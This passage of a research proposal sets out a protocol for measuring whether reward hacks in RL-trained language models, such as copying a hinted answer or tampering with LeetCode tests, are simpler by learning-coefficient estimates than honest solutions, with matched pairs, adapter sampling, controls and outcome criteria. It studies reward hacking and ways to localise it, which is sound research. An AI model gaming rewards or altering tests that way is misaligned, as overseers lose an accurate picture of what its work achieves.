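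Starting models also differ in ways that are harder to measure than a mix of answers. Yudelson and Ivanov report that Kimi started with a lower tendency to hack than GPT-OSS. Kimi never found a hack in one of their sets of environments, though they also had more trouble tuning its training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the outcome of training as combining selection with an implicit prior over patterns of thinking, and compares this to Bayesian updating. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate from a very low starting probability if the training tasks are diverse enough.

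Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to measure such influences directly. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, report testing it on several training pipelines and models. If these pressures fully account for how often a model hacks, a difference in the LLC would add little to the explanation.

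### A protocol for matched pairs

The twelve-digit task is the best place to start. Its prompts contain a hint in which only the last two digits are right, so a model can hack by copying it. The model is small, the answers are short, and both the hack and the honest solution can earn full reward.

All pairs should start from the same Qwen2-0.5B model, fine-tuned as in the original experiment on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. The original hack came from ordinary reinforcement learning and the honest solution from training with audits, so a difference in their coefficients could come from the training method. Training both members of a pair with audits would avoid this. The audit correction lowers the probability of audited hacks while leaving the growth in accepted answers unchanged. Swapping the labels would make it lower the probability of correct answers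 instead, producing a hack by the same method.

The common loss is regret under the two-digit checker, since both solutions need to be close to a minimum of the sampler's loss. In the original runs, the hack's regret was 0.006 and the honest solution's was at most 0.028. At nβ = 100, these regrets could lower the estimates by about 0.6 and 2.8. Training both models until the checker accepts 99.9% of their answers would reduce the error to about 0.1. The end of this training should use the checker's reward alone, to confirm that the honest model stays honest without audits. The factor p(1 − p) suggests the honest model would change only slowly, because p is close to 1.

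This loss effectively narrows the comparison to working out the last two digits versus copying them. The honest model's skill at the first ten digits affects its coefficient only where the last two depend on the same weights. A sampling chain started from the honest model could drift into hacking, so researchers should also test the sampled models on all twelve digits and report how many remain honest.

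At each step, the sampler needs newly generated answers and the ordinary gradient of regret. Group-based training algorithms often rescale rewards among answers to the same prompt, which gives some prompts more weight than they have in the regret.

### What sampling only the adapter changes

Many of these experiments trained only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen weights of the original model. A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Sampling only the adapter moves far fewer parameters, which might avoid the trouble Ji and colleagues had with whole-model sampling, but it measures a different coefficient from the whole-model one.

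Suppose one part of an adapter has ten input weights aᵢ and one output weight b, and the task requires it to change ten frozen weights by amounts cᵢ. The loss is the sum of (b·aᵢ − cᵢ)². If every cᵢ is zero, setting b to zero is enough to bring the loss to zero, and this part adds 1/2 to λ. It adds 5 if any cᵢ is nonzero, because b·aᵢ must then equal cᵢ for all ten weights.

An adapter coefficient therefore depends heavily on how much a solution changes the starting model. An honest solution that reuses existing skills could have a lower adapter coefficient than a hack that needs new mechanisms, even if the honest solution has the higher coefficient when all the weights can vary. Both results would be valid, but they apply to different cases. If training can change only the adapter, the adapter coefficient belongs in the free energy formula. A claim about the whole solution requires a sampler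 that varies all the weights.

With a model of half a billion parameters, researchers could try sampling over all the weights and over the adapter weights alone. A checkpoint with almost no regret is close to a minimum whichever weights the sampler varies, so the same pairs of checkpoints would serve for both measurements. If whole-model sampling fails its diagnostics, any conclusion should be limited to adapter training.

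Adapters offer another way to make pairs. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, direct the updates from detected hacks into a separate adapter and remove it after training. In small models, this prevented hacks, and the models still learned the intended task. One run would provide both a hacking model with the adapter and a more honest one without it. But removing an adapter is equivalent to setting it to zero, where it adds very little to λ, so the honest model would look simple partly because its adapter was removed. Pairs from separate runs avoid this bias.

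### Settings, seeds and controls

Researchers should choose the sampler settings on two pilot pairs and leave those pairs out of the results. A reasonable sweep would cover nβ from 30 to 1,000, localisation strengths from 0.1 to 1,000 and several step sizes for each combination. They should then write down the main setting, the alternatives they will report and the rule for rejecting a chain. Both checkpoints in a pair need the same nβ and localisation strength. Whoever judges whether a chain has settled should not know which checkpoint is the reward-hacking one.

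Before sampling an adapter, researchers should give its two thin matrices equal norms, so that differences in scale do not create a false gap between coefficient estimates.

The gridworld results suggest how many pairs are needed. At equal reward, a randomly chosen goal-seeking agent would have a lower estimate than a corner-seeking one about 17% of the time. If hacks and honest solutions differed this clearly, there would be only a 47% chance of seeing the expected order in at least nine of ten pairs, but an 89% chance of seeing it in at least 15 of 20. If there were no real difference, 20 pairs would split 15 to 5 or wider, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

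Each of the twenty pairs should have its own seed, shared by the hack and the honest model. Three controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Honest against honest:** Compare honest models from different seeds, and compare some trained with audits to others trained with a checker that reads all twelve digits. This shows how much estimates vary when behaviour does not.
- **Hack against hack:** Do the same with hacks, comparing some trained with swapped labels to others trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.
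- **One honest model on two losses:** Measure it with the two-digit checker and again with a checker that reads all twelve digits. Its coefficient under the two-digit checker cannot be the higher one, so a clear reversal would mean that the estimates are unreliable.

The same design could then be used in the LeetCode environment, where the tests check the whole program unless the model tampers with them, so most of the honest model's skill would count towards its coefficient. The hacking models would need to be paired with models trained with a penalty for hacks, and the common loss should use only problems on which both models almost always earn full reward. Using one set of answers to select those problems and another to measure regret would avoid choosing problems that a model had passed by luck.

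Sampling takes much more compute there. One training run took about 12 GPU-hours, so a sampling chain of 2,000 steps with batches of the same size would take about 120 GPU-hours. A first study might have to use fewer pairs.

### Results for and against a simpler hack

The hypothesis that the hack has a lower coefficient than the honest solution would gain support if the hack's estimate were lower in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. The direction of the difference should stay the same at the other settings chosen in advance, and the two-loss control should give the right order. The typical gap between a hack and an honest model should also be larger than the gaps between two honest models or two hacks. If it is not, hacks may still be simpler on average, but a single pair of checkpoints would provide little evidence.

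A lower estimate for the honest model in at least 15 pairs, under the same conditions, would count against the hypothesis. This task favours the hack, because the loophole is in every prompt and copying takes little skill. If the hack were more complex even here, that would be strong evidence against a general rule that hacks are simpler. A lower coefficient for the hack would be much weaker evidence about hacks that work only on some tasks or take skill to carry out.

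A split between 6 and 14 would favour neither side, but it would not show that the coefficients are equal, because even a gap too small to distinguish from noise can change the odds greatly. Researchers should also not count a result if the honest chains drifted into hacking or if the order of the coefficients depends on the localisation strength.

Even if the hack had a clearly lower coefficient than the honest solution, that would not show that the lower coefficient caused training to end in the hack. In the original experiment, the model may have learned to copy the hint because copying was easy to learn from the demonstrations. To separate the two explanations, researchers could start from models that hack at different rates, train them with the checker's reward alone, and see whether those that rarely hack at first still end up hacking. If the outcome simply follows the starting rate,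 the coefficient probably doesn't determine it.
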